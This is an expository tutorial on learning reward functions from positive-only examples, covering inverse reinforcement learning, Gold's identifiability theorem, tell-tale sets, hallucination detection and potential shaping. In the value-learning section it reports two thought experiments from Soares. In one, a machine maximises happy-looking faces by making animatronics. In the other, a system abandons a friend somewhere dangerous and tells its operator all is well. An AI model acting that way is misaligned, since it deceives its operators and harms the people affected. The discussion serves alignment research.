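# Identifying reward functions from positive-only examples of successful behaviour

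## The problem and the terms it needs

Reward inference from positive-only examples is the problem of working out what someone wanted using only examples in which they got it. Suppose a developer gives an AI system ten thousand photographs of happy people and wants it to bring about more of what the photographs show. The developer means living people who are glad about something. Every photograph fits that goal, but also fits "smiling faces", "human-shaped objects that look cheerful", and perhaps "people in good light". The collection has no counterexamples, such as a smiling mannequin labelled "wrong", so the photographs alone give the system no reason to prefer the developer's reading. Similarly, a household robot given only pictures of tidy kitchens has to work out whether its owner wanted the dishes clean or merely out of sight.

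A system's *operators* are the people whose goals it should serve. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is; in the simplest case it gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but they tend to leave things out. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must merge onto a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that does the opposite. This rule ignores the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and tune their relative weights. People who merge every day balance these factors without writing down a rule, which makes recordings of their driving an attractive substitute for one.

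### Three kinds of data without failures

*Positive-only data* contain successes and no labelled failures. The fullest kind is the *demonstration*, a record of how a competent person did the task, usually as a sequence of situations with the action the person took in each. In an early example, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) chose driving as a task where it is hard to write down exactly how the driver's aims trade off. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter project in which engineers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. In a current example with robot arms, *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on camera recordings of successful manipulation, each paired with the goal in words, and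 use no failures, real or synthetic. They observe that successful demonstrations are increasingly abundant, while the behaviour a robot produces as it works, including what it does after dropping an object, has no detailed scores.

*Success examples* keep the outcome and drop the path to it. In the door-opening case that Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, use, the person supplies pictures of the door standing open and the robot must find its own way of getting there. Such examples are easy to supply. Someone with two arms can make them for a robot with one, or find them on the internet without being able to do the task at all. But a lot of information goes missing. Imagine 100 photographs of pictures hanging on walls, 80 of them on nails and 20 on adhesive strips. If the person made 160 attempts with nails and 20 with strips, then nails work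 half the time and strips always work. If the person made 80 attempts with nails and 200 with strips, then nails always work and strips fail nine times in ten. The photographs are the same in both stories. In symbols, the chance that a situation *s* counts as a success is

p(success | s) = p(s | success) × p(success) / p(s),

and success examples supply only the factor p(s | success). Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that any method which learns from them must assume something about p(s), that is, about how often the person was in each situation to begin with.

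The third kind consists of *correct answers to questions*. It arises in *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage at which developers train a language model on prompts paired with good responses, often written by experts. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the problem of learning from demonstrations reduced to a single step, where the question is the situation and the whole answer is the action. A mathematics question can have millions of correct answers that differ in approach, wording or punctuation. In their setting, the training set shows one of them, and the model needs to produce only one. The difficulty is that a single correct answer shows the valid argument together with the writer's habits of layout and phrasing. Those habits, like the good light in the photographs, are *spurious features*, properties that accompany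 success in the data without being part of the goal.

Calling all this material "successful" is an assumption, because human experts make mistakes and some developers use answers that other models wrote. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, therefore do not require the demonstrator to be optimal. They ask only that the learner score about as well as the demonstrator.

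### A house with three rooms

An *environment* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that determine the next state. Formally, it is a Markov decision process without a reward function, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Most of the ideas here can be illustrated with a robot that moves among three rooms in a row, with the hall on the left, the kitchen in the middle and the study on the right. At each step it can go left, go right or stay. The reward function gives 1 for each step that ends in the study and 0 otherwise.

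A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. We compare policies by their total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy is "go right until the study, then stay", starting in the hall. The first step ends in the kitchen and earns nothing, and each later step earns 1, so the total is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, the highest any policy can achieve. A policy that moves or stays with equal probability at each step in the hall, but is otherwise the same, earns about 8.2 on average.

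*Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. Here it is about 0.8 for the hesitant policy and 9 for a policy that never leaves the hall. A policy can be optimal under a learner's wrong reward function and still have high regret under the operator's true one.

### Consistent rewards and three ways to fail

Now the reward is hidden. A learner that knows the layout of the house sees only where an operator steers the robot, which moves right from the hall, right from the kitchen, and then stays in the study. The reward function above explains this behaviour. So does one that adds 0.5 for the kitchen, since the operator would still pass through the kitchen and stop in the study. With the hall fixed at 0 and the study at 1, any value for the kitchen between −9 and 1 makes the observed policy optimal. Above 1 the robot should have stopped in the kitchen, and below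 −9 it should never have left the hall. Reward functions that fit the data equally well under the stated assumptions are called *consistent rewards*. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a similar example on a larger grid, where an agent takes the shortest path to a square x and nobody can tell from this whether a square y along the way also has a reward.

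A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if the data would only narrow it to a set. Skalse and Abate (2024) formalise this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by treating the data source as a function f from reward functions to behaviour. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ produce the same data, so no amount of it can distinguish them.

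Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, which Amin and Singh liken to counting in a different currency, changes no decision. As long as the house stays as it is, the learner can also pick any value for the kitchen strictly between −9 and 1 without incurring regret, because all of these values lead to the same policy. But suppose someone locks the door between the kitchen and the study. If the operator values the kitchen at 0.5, the robot should go there and stay, for a total of 5. A learner that had settled on −0.5 keeps the robot in the hall and earns 0, so its regret rises from 0 to 5. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for the behavioural models in common use, the ambiguity is harmless while the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but that this is not guaranteed in a new environment.

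It helps to keep three causes of failure apart, since they call for different remedies.

One problem is too little data. If the learner has only seen the robot start from the kitchen, a kitchen value of −20 fits everything it has seen. One recording that starts in the hall rules out that value, because an operator who disliked the kitchen that much would have left the robot there in the hall.

More recordings from the same house help only until the learner reaches the range from −9 to 1. To resolve the remaining ambiguity, the learner needs a different kind of evidence, such as behaviour in the house with the locked door, or an extra assumption.

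Every learner starts from a *reward class*, the list of reward functions that it considers possible. The remaining failure, which is harder to notice, occurs when the true goal is not on that list. The goal can be missing even from an enormous list. Joshi and colleagues give the example of all the rewards that a neural network can compute as its weights vary, which for N weights of 32 bits each means at most 2 to the power 32N functions. Say the learner in the three-room house considers just two possibilities, "1 for the study and nothing else" and "1 for the hall and nothing else", while the operator values the study at 1 and the kitchen at 0.5. The recordings eliminate the hall. The other candidate fits every observation perfectly, so by the definition above the learner has identified the goal. But that goal is wrong, and no one can tell this from the data until someone locks the door.

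A learner also needs a model of the *planner*, the mapping from what people want to what they do, including their mistakes and biases. The three-room example assumed a flawless planner. Skalse and Abate treat errors in the model of the planner as a separate problem from ambiguity, and find that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to value learning

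In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed the reverse problem of recovering the reward from the behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. According to Arora and Doshi, one use Russell had in mind was modelling people and animals, whose reward functions are difficult to specify. Russell also argued that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. A small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, but the goal behind it usually still applies. As the locked door example shows, this benefit depends on having picked the right reward from among those consistent with the behaviour.

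Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised the idea. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing one of them. Two assume the learner knows the entire policy, and the third covers the more realistic case where it has only a finite number of recorded trajectories. They also identified the main obstacle, *degeneracy*, which means that the set is large and always includes the reward that is the same everywhere. To choose among the rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but the preference comes from the researchers, not the data.

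The example of happy people at the start of this section comes from a different line of work. In *The Value Learning Problem*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) asks how a machine much more capable than people could learn what its operators value. He begins with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a simple system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent machine that produces as much recognised emotion as possible. Vast numbers of easily made animatronic figures would score highest under that goal. Soares argues that this happens because the goal counts happy-looking objects and includes no term for their size or moral worth. Nearly every happy-looking object so far has been a human of roughly normal size, so past experience gives almost no information about what happens when those properties change,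 and a machine that maximises the count will let them go to extremes. Forbidding animatronics would not help much, since the machine would switch to the next easiest way of raising the count. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares then considers learning the goal from labelled outcomes, imagining a training set of real cases of happy people, rated high, and real cases of pointless suffering, rated low. A goal that rates the animatronic figures highly still fits these data, because nobody thought to include such figures and rate them low. Positive-only data would leave out the suffering, so even more goals would fit. This is a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine, and Soares reports no trials. But even without superintelligence, examples cannot show whether a property matters if it never varies among them.

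Soares allows that a system with a good enough model of people might already contain the information that people care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty is getting the system to use that information, because it can understand what its makers intended without being built to pursue it. One remedy is for the system to identify properties that its examples give no information about and ask about them. Another is for it to model its operators and infer their preferences. Soares considers inverse reinforcement learning only a partial step in that direction, because existing versions tie preferences to observations. Suppose an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life more pleasant. Judged by what the operator observes, that may be the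 better outcome, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would choose it.

Anyone who trains a system on successes therefore has three questions to answer. First, can the examples, together with assumptions the trainer is willing to defend, identify the goal, or at least narrow it enough for the intended use? Second, how can the trainer discover that the system relies on a spurious feature if that feature was present in every success in its training data? Third, what can someone who has only watched people act guarantee about what those people value, and under what stated conditions?

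## Why successes alone do not rule out a goal that is too broad

When a reward is always 1 or 0, a goal is the set of outcomes that count as success. With the photographs of happy people, the set "anything that looks like a cheerful human" contains the developer's whole goal and also the smiling mannequins. A success can rule out a candidate goal only by falling outside it. More photographs can therefore show that a guess is too narrow, but they cannot show that this one is too broad, because every success falls inside it.

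A learner can try to avoid choosing too broad a goal by starting with a narrow guess and widening it only when an example does not fit. Whether this works depends on the set of candidate goals, and the theory that explains when it does began with Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). According to Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, Gold was partly motivated by the question of how children learn languages.

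In Gold's model, a language is a set of sentences, and the target is one of a known family of languages. The learner receives sentences from the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every sentence of the target appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. It *identifies the target in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It gets no feedback on its guesses and need not detect when it has reached that point. A family is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it.

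Gold's sense of "identifiable" is stricter than the one used so far. An infinite stream that shows every success fixes the goal uniquely, because the goal is then just the set of things shown, but Gold requires the learner to settle on the correct goal after finitely many examples.

Reading "language" as "set of successes" is an interpretation, since Gold was not writing about rewards. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives some grounds for it. Gold's proof does not depend on the internal structure of the sentences, and each sentence may carry any amount of information about its context. A "sentence" can then be a photograph, an answer or a finished kitchen. The interpretation fits success examples and correct answers best. It ignores degrees of success and anything a demonstration reveals through the actions the operator could have taken but did not.

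### Gold's proof

Suppose the possible outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the family consists of every finite set of outcomes plus the infinite set of all outcomes. Gold proved that no learner can identify this whole family from successes. The argument, roughly as Johnson presents it, pits the learner against an opponent who chooses the examples.

1. The opponent shows outcome 1 again and again. This is a complete presentation of the goal {1}, so a learner that can identify {1} must at some point guess it.
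2. Once the learner has guessed {1}, the opponent shows outcome 2 again and again. Both members of {1, 2} have now appeared and nothing else has, so the learner must at some point guess {1, 2}.
3. The opponent then moves on to outcome 3, waits for the guess {1, 2, 3}, and continues in the same way.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, say by never guessing {1, 2, 3}, the opponent repeats outcome 3 forever, and the learner fails on a finite goal despite seeing every outcome in it. If the learner passes every stage, every outcome eventually appears, so the stream is a complete presentation of the infinite set. But the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely many times, so it never settles on the infinite one. Either way, the learner fails to identify some goal in the family.

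A learner is a fixed rule that turns a list of examples into a guess, so for any given learner the opponent could work out in advance a stream of examples that defeats it. This is true whatever the learner's memory, computing power or biases, a point on which Johnson corrects several authors. It is also true of a learner that treats the continued absence of some kind of sentence as indirect evidence against it, as one proposal suggested. Such a learner might switch to a smaller set when nothing outside that set has turned up in 1,000 examples, but some stream still defeats it because it is still following a fixed rule.

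The difficulty comes from how the possible goals relate to one another, not from how complicated each one is. Any goal considered alone is trivial to identify, because the learner can always guess it. The problem arises when the family contains an endless chain of finite sets, each inside the next, together with the infinite set that combines them all. Without the infinite set, the learner can guess exactly the outcomes it has seen so far, and it is right once every member of the goal has appeared. With the infinite set included, a learner this cautious never guesses it, even when it is the goal. A bolder learner sometimes guesses it when the goal is one of the finite sets, and later successes cannot reveal the mistake because every outcome in the finite set also belongs to the infinite one.

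Johnson nevertheless doubts that the theorem reveals much about children, because it requires success on every possible stream, including bizarre ones that no family would produce. Johnson compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which proves that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, yet creates no problem for real calculators. This is a fair objection to using the theorem in psychology, but identification can fail even without contrived orderings. In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider examples drawn at random from a distribution that gives every member of the target some chance of appearing. Exactly the same families are identifiable as when an opponent orders the examples, at least without the privacy constraints that are the paper's main subject. Gold's criterion is also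 lenient in setting no deadline. Johnson points out that with a deadline of n examples, even a family of two overlapping sets can be impossible to identify, because all n examples may come from the overlap.

### Tell-tale sets

Angluin (1980) found the exact condition under which a learner can identify a family of sets. Every set S in the family must have a *tell-tale*, a finite subset T of S such that no proper subset of S in the family contains T. In symbols, no S′ in the family satisfies T ⊆ S′ ⊊ S.

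A learner can safely guess S once all of S's tell-tale T has appeared among the successes. The true goal contains every success, so it contains T, and by the definition of a tell-tale it cannot be a smaller set inside S. Either S is the true goal, or the true goal has a member outside S that will eventually appear among the successes and show that the guess was wrong.

A learner built on this idea keeps the candidates in a list. After t examples, it searches the first t candidates and guesses the first one that fits all the examples and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If the true goal is seventh, each of the first six candidates either lacks one of the successes or strictly contains the true goal. A candidate that lacks a success is ruled out when that success arrives. A candidate that strictly contains the true goal is never guessed, because its tell-tale must include something outside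 the true goal and so never appears in full. The learner therefore eventually settles on the seventh candidate.

In Gold's family the infinite set has no tell-tale, because every finite subset T of it is also in the family. But a family can contain infinitely many nested goals and still be identifiable. One example is the family "multiples of n", with one goal for each whole number n. The tell-tale for the multiples of ten is the number 10, because the only sets in the family that contain 10 are the multiples of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and each of these includes every multiple of ten. The learner can take the greatest common divisor of the examples. After 40 and 60 it guesses "multiples of 20", and after 30 it corrects this to "multiples of 10". If that is the goal, the guess never changes again.

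*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) includes a simple family of goals that is much harder to learn from successes alone. The outcomes are the integers, and either all of them are acceptable or all but one are, as with an operator who may have a single prohibition. Any integer could be the exception. The goal "everything is acceptable" has no tell-tale, because after any finite number of examples some integer has not appeared, and a learner that sees only acceptable outcomes cannot tell whether that integer is forbidden or has just not come up yet.

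Gold's theorem does not apply to a finite reward class, such as the rewards that a given neural network can compute. In a finite family, each set has only finitely many smaller rivals, and a tell-tale needs at most one example to exclude each of them. But identification can still require exhaustive data. If there are a million possible outcomes and at most one is prohibited, the only tell-tale for "everything is acceptable" is the full million.

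### Recognising failures without having seen any

A trainer might not need to know the goal if correct examples are enough to detect when a system produces something incorrect. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Gold's framework. The detector receives a stream of correct statements from an unknown set K. It can also check whether any given statement is in G, the set of statements a language model would produce. From some point on, it must answer correctly whether G contains any *hallucinations*, which are statements outside K.

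Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a family if and only if identification is, even though detection requires only a yes-or-no verdict on one model, while identification requires naming K.

Half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements in a fixed list of all statements and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the identifier's current guess. The guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and if G contains a false statement, the detector reaches it after finitely many steps.

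The reverse construction uses a detector, if one exists, to identify K. It takes the first t candidates that fit the examples, runs the detector on each one as if it were a model's output, and guesses the first candidate that the detector passes. A candidate that lacks some correct statement is eliminated when that statement appears in the examples. A candidate that is too broad contains statements outside K, so the detector must eventually flag it. The true set survives both tests. A working detector would therefore supply the information about excess breadth that successes do not provide, so no such detector can exist where identification is impossible.

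Labelled failures make both hallucination detection and identification possible for every countable family, meaning every family whose members can be put in a list. Karbasi and colleagues let the detector eventually see every possible statement, each marked correct or incorrect. The detector reports a hallucination once a statement marked incorrect turns up in G. Any error in G appears in the stream after finitely many steps, and the detector never raises a false alarm when G has no errors. The identification result goes back to Gold. The learner guesses the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one differs from it on at least one item, and the label on that item rules that candidate out.

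Karbasi and colleagues present this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. The support is qualitative. The theorem assumes that every incorrect statement eventually appears with a correct label, whereas human raters label only a tiny sample and sometimes make mistakes. The paper does not establish how many labelled failures a detector needs or whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

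### Producing successes without knowing the goal

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's set-up but changed the task. At each step, their learner produces one item it has not yet seen, rather than naming the target set. It succeeds if, from some point on, every item it produces belongs to the target. They proved that a learner can succeed for every countable family of infinite sets.

In the family with at most one prohibition, a learner can generate acceptable integers without identifying the target. After t examples, it names an integer greater than t that has not appeared. If the forbidden integer is 5,000, the learner may name it early on, but after 5,000 examples every integer it names is acceptable. It never finds out which integer was forbidden, or whether any was. Generation is easier than identification because the learner can draw from one part of the target and ignore the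 rest.

The result depends on that freedom. Karbasi and colleagues cite several papers showing that generation becomes harder when the learner must cover the breadth of the target, and in some versions as hard as identification. Privacy requirements widen the gap between the two tasks. *Differential privacy* requires that changing a single example barely alter the probabilities of the learner's outputs. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that generation remains possible for every countable family under this constraint, but private identification fails against an opponent whenever the family contains two infinite sets, one inside the other.

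The difference between generation and detection matters a good deal for reward inference. A system that only has to give one correct answer to each question, as in the setting that Joshi and colleagues study, has a task much like generation. A reward model that must score whatever another system proposes has a task closer to detection, so positive results about generation give no reason to expect it to succeed.

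A generator can succeed without being able to detect that it has. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies two stronger requirements for learners that output a whole infinite set of items at each step. A *stable* generator eventually stops changing its set. A *certifiable* generator eventually signals that its set is safe, which it may do only if the set lies inside every candidate that still fits the examples. The paper shows that certifiable generation is strictly harder than stable generation, which is strictly harder than generation alone.

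If at most one integer is forbidden, then after any finite number of examples, each unseen integer could still be the forbidden one, so only the integers already seen are acceptable under every remaining candidate. The learner in the previous example will behave perfectly from some point on, but neither it nor anyone else who has seen only the examples can confirm that it has reached that point.

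### Lists, pairs and questions

Labelling every failure is a lot to ask, and researchers have recently studied several weaker kinds of help.

Charikar and colleagues let the learner name k candidates at each step and require only that, from some point on, at least one of them be right. This works exactly when the family splits into k parts that are each identifiable in Gold's sense. For the family with at most one prohibition, two guesses are enough. One is always "everything is acceptable". The other is that the forbidden integer is the first one, in some fixed order, that the learner has not yet seen. If 7 is forbidden, every integer before 7 in that order eventually appears and 7 never does, so the second guess is correct from then on. If the operator may have up to two prohibitions, two guesses are not enough but three are. For some families, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

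In ordinary classification, a learner would not need to return a list of candidates, because it could test them on fresh labelled data and keep the best. Here, fresh successes cannot rule out a goal that is too broad, because "everything is acceptable" fits all of them. Someone with other information must therefore make the final choice from the list. The list may still help if an operator can compare two goals more easily than write one down.

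Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, consider pairs of outcomes of which exactly one is a success, with no indication of which. Every success appears in some pair, though some failures may never appear. They prove that, when the data contain no errors, every family of goals identifiable from such pairs is also identifiable from successes alone, but the reverse does not hold, even though the pairs include failures. Suppose two candidate goals have no outcome in common. A single success settles which is right, but a stream that always pairs an outcome from one goal with an outcome from the other fits both goals, however long it runs.

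Errors in the data can prevent a learner from identifying the goal from successes alone, even when paired data still suffices. Suppose the operator forbids exactly one outcome. The learner can find it from clean successes, but not if a single mistaken example presents it as a success, because a stream that shows every outcome is consistent with any prohibition. In the paired data, every correct pair contains the forbidden outcome, so the learner can count, for each outcome, the pairs that omit it. This count stops growing for the forbidden outcome, since only corrupted pairs omit it, and grows without limit for every other outcome. The method works for any finite number of corrupted pairs, even if the learner does not know how many there are.

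Questions are the most powerful of these aids. If a learner can ask whether an outcome counts as a success, it can go through all the outcomes in turn and build the labelled stream itself. If there is at most one prohibition, the learner assumes that every integer is acceptable until it gets a "no", then permanently excludes that integer. Mansouri and colleagues find that with such questions, requiring a generator to be stable no longer rules out any countable family, although certification remains impossible for some. An operator with no prohibitions answers "yes" every time, and after a thousand answers the learner still cannot rule out a prohibition on an integer it has not asked about.

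### What if some successes never appear?

All the positive results so far about learning from successes assume that the learner eventually sees every success. Even the simplest cases depend on this assumption. The robot with the pictures of tidy kitchens has two goals to choose between, "dishes clean and put away" and "dishes out of sight", and every kitchen that meets the first also meets the second. If every success eventually appears, the robot should assume the first goal until it sees a picture of a tidy kitchen with dirty dishes in the cupboard, and then switch to the second. Now suppose the owner would be content with dirty dishes in the cupboard but only ever photographs the kitchen after washing up. The pictures would then be the same under either goal, so the robot could not identify the right one, even with only two candidates.

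Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, drop the assumption altogether and let the examples be random draws from any distribution, which need not match any candidate. Their first aim is to find a candidate that leaves out as little of the data as possible. For any countable family in which some candidate achieves the lowest possible rate of omission, a learner can approach that rate almost exponentially fast. However, this standard does not penalise breadth. If one of the candidates is "everything", the learner can meet the standard by always guessing it, because it leaves out nothing. They call surplus items "statistically invisible" in positive samples.

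They then add the requirement that no equally good candidate lie strictly inside the chosen one. A learner can meet this requirement too, again almost exponentially fast, if at least one of the best candidates has a tell-tale made up entirely of outcomes that can occur in the data. They also construct a family in which every set has a tell-tale, but any deterministic learner that succeeds whenever this condition holds fails for some distribution that violates it. So decisive examples must exist, and the process that generates the data must be able to produce them.

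The positive results on generation also depend on the data matching the candidates. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju show that if the data can come from any distribution, for every generator there is some distribution on which it is almost always wrong at infinitely many sample sizes.

### The size principle

People often draw conclusions from which examples are missing. Someone who hears 10, 40, 60 and 90 as examples of acceptable numbers between 1 and 100 will probably think of multiples of ten before even numbers, although all four are even. Gold's theorem rules out this inference only for a learner that does not know how the examples were chosen.

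Suppose the learner knows that each example is a uniform random draw from the goal set, with repeats allowed. There are 10 multiples of ten up to 100, so the probability of drawing the four examples under that goal is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. There are 50 even numbers, so the probability under the broader goal is (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. The examples are therefore 5⁴ = 625 times as likely under "multiples of ten". In general, if two sets both contain all n examples and one set is r times as large as the other, the examples are rⁿ times as likely under the smaller set. Cognitive scientists call this the *size principle*.

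The learner multiplies this ratio by its initial odds. If it initially considered "even numbers" 100 times as plausible, it ends up favouring "multiples of ten" by only 6.25 to 1. Further multiples of ten would make the broader goal less probable without ruling it out, and a single 38 would restore it by ruling out "multiples of ten".

Applied in full, this kind of reasoning gets around Gold's theorem. Suppose the learner knows the probability of every example under every candidate goal, and no two candidates have the same probabilities. If it gives each candidate in a countable family a positive initial weight and updates by Bayes' rule, then with probability 1 nearly all the weight ends up on the true goal. In Gold's family, suppose each finite set produces its outcomes uniformly at random, and the infinite set produces outcome 1 half the time, outcome 2 a quarter of the time, and so on.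 In the long run, outcome 2 makes up half of the examples under the goal {1, 2}, but only a quarter under the infinite set, which also produces larger numbers. If the examples are drawn at random from an unknown distribution, the learner can't compare goals this way, so it can identify no more families than it could if an opponent chose the examples.

The ratio therefore depends on the sampling rule, which someone has to supply, and Eysenbach and colleagues found the same kind of assumption unavoidable for success examples. Suppose the four numbers came from a price list on which every price is a multiple of ten, regardless of which prices the operator would accept. Both goals then make the data equally probable, so the correct ratio is 1 to 1. A learner that still assumes uniform draws will calculate 625 to 1, and more data will only increase its confidence, to nearly 10 million to 1 after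 ten examples. Training by maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate that makes the examples most probable, can fail in the same way when its sampling rule is wrong.

In the example of the photographs of happy people, suppose half of the scenes the developer would accept are in good light, but the photographer works only on sunny days. After 20 pictures, a learner that wrongly assumes they are a uniform sample of acceptable scenes will favour "happy people in good light" over "happy people" by more than a million to one. The learner needed a sampling rule to have grounds for rejecting the mannequins, but this wrong one makes it reject happy people standing in the shade.

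## Which rewards fit a demonstrated policy

A demonstration, unlike a picture of a finished task, shows which actions the operator passed over, but this doesn't rule out goals that are too broad. Even if the learner has unlimited recordings and so knows the operator's whole policy, knows the environment, and can assume that the operator acts optimally, a *constant reward* still fits whatever the operator does. It gives every state the same reward, so all policies earn the same total and all are optimal. It is the counterpart of the goal "everything is acceptable".

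Watching the operator in more environments does not rule out a constant reward. An operator who is indifferent between all states may do anything, including walk to the study and stay there, just like an operator who wants to be in the study. Amin and Singh add that a learner guaranteed to recognise an indifferent operator would have to misjudge some others, so they require a learner to find the right reward only when the true reward is not constant. They also disregard differences of scale and differences of a fixed amount in every state, because these do not change which policies are optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal policies in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

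### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave an exact test for whether a reward function makes a given policy optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh use, R is a list with one reward per state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π is the same table for the actions that the policy π picks. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

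(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality must hold in every state.

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the *value* of each state, which is the total discounted reward from starting there and following π. Multiplying this list by P_a gives the average value of the next state after action a. The condition therefore requires that, in each state, the policy's action leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does. The current state's reward does not affect the comparison, because the operator gets it whichever action comes next.

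In the three-room house, let the hall give a reward of 0, the kitchen k and the study 1. Under the observed policy, the study has value 10, the kitchen k + 9 and the hall 0.9k + 8.1. In the hall, going right is at least as good as staying if k + 9 ≥ 0.9k + 8.1, which means k ≥ −9. In the kitchen, going right is at least as good as staying if 10 ≥ k + 9, which means k ≤ 1. The other comparisons add no limits, so k can range from −9 to 1, as given earlier. A constant reward also passes the test, because it makes all the values equal and every comparison a tie.

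Each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the consistent rewards form a region with flat sides, and any weighted average of two of them is also consistent. An algorithm that returns a single reward needs a further rule to choose one from this region. Ng and Russell, for example, prefer the one with the widest margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes algorithms as different principles for making this choice.

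### When ambiguity does no harm

The size of the region does not show whether the ambiguity matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) developed a general way to work this out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A function f maps each reward function to the data it would produce, and so divides reward functions into groups that produce identical data.

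They then treat the intended use as a second function, g. For example, g might return the optimal policies for a reward in a particular environment. This function also divides the reward functions into groups, such that any member of a group would serve equally well. The ambiguity is harmless if every group under f lies inside a single group under g, or in symbols if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

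In the original three-room house, f and g both put kitchen values of 0.5 and −0.5 in the same group. If someone locks the door to the study, g puts them in different groups.

If two rewards produce the same data, anything a learner computes from that data, such as an estimate of how good each action is, will also be the same for both, so further processing cannot tell them apart. Combining two data sources helps if each separates some rewards that the other does not. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar ambiguities when they come from the same environment, so behaviour in a second environment, or under a second discount factor, is a more promising supplement.

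They describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged. The reward, written R(s, a, s′), can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Two kinds of change account for most of the ambiguity in demonstrations.

### Potential shaping in a corridor

Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, with 0 for any terminal state, where the episode ends. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward R with

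R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping changes the reward for each step by adding the discounted potential of the state reached and subtracting the potential of the state left. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change can alter the optimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. They were studying reward design, where engineers often add bonuses for progress to help a system learn, and they traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that do not have this form.

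Consider a corridor with two ordinary states, A and B, and a terminal state, G. The action "right" moves the robot from A to B or from B to G, and the action "stay" leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else. Now give B a potential of 5, and A and G a potential of 0. The new rewards are:

- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- B to G: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4
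- staying at B: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5
- staying at A: 0

The operator only wants the agent to reach the goal, but the new reward function gives a reward of −4 for reaching it. The best policy is still to go right at every step.

| Start | Plan | Total under the true reward | Total under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right | 0.9 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 |
| A | right, then stay at B forever | 0 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |
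| A | stay forever | 0 | 0 |
| B | right | 1 | −4 |
| B | stay once, then right | 0.9 | −0.5 − 0.9 × 4 = −4.1 |
| B | stay forever | 0 | −5 |

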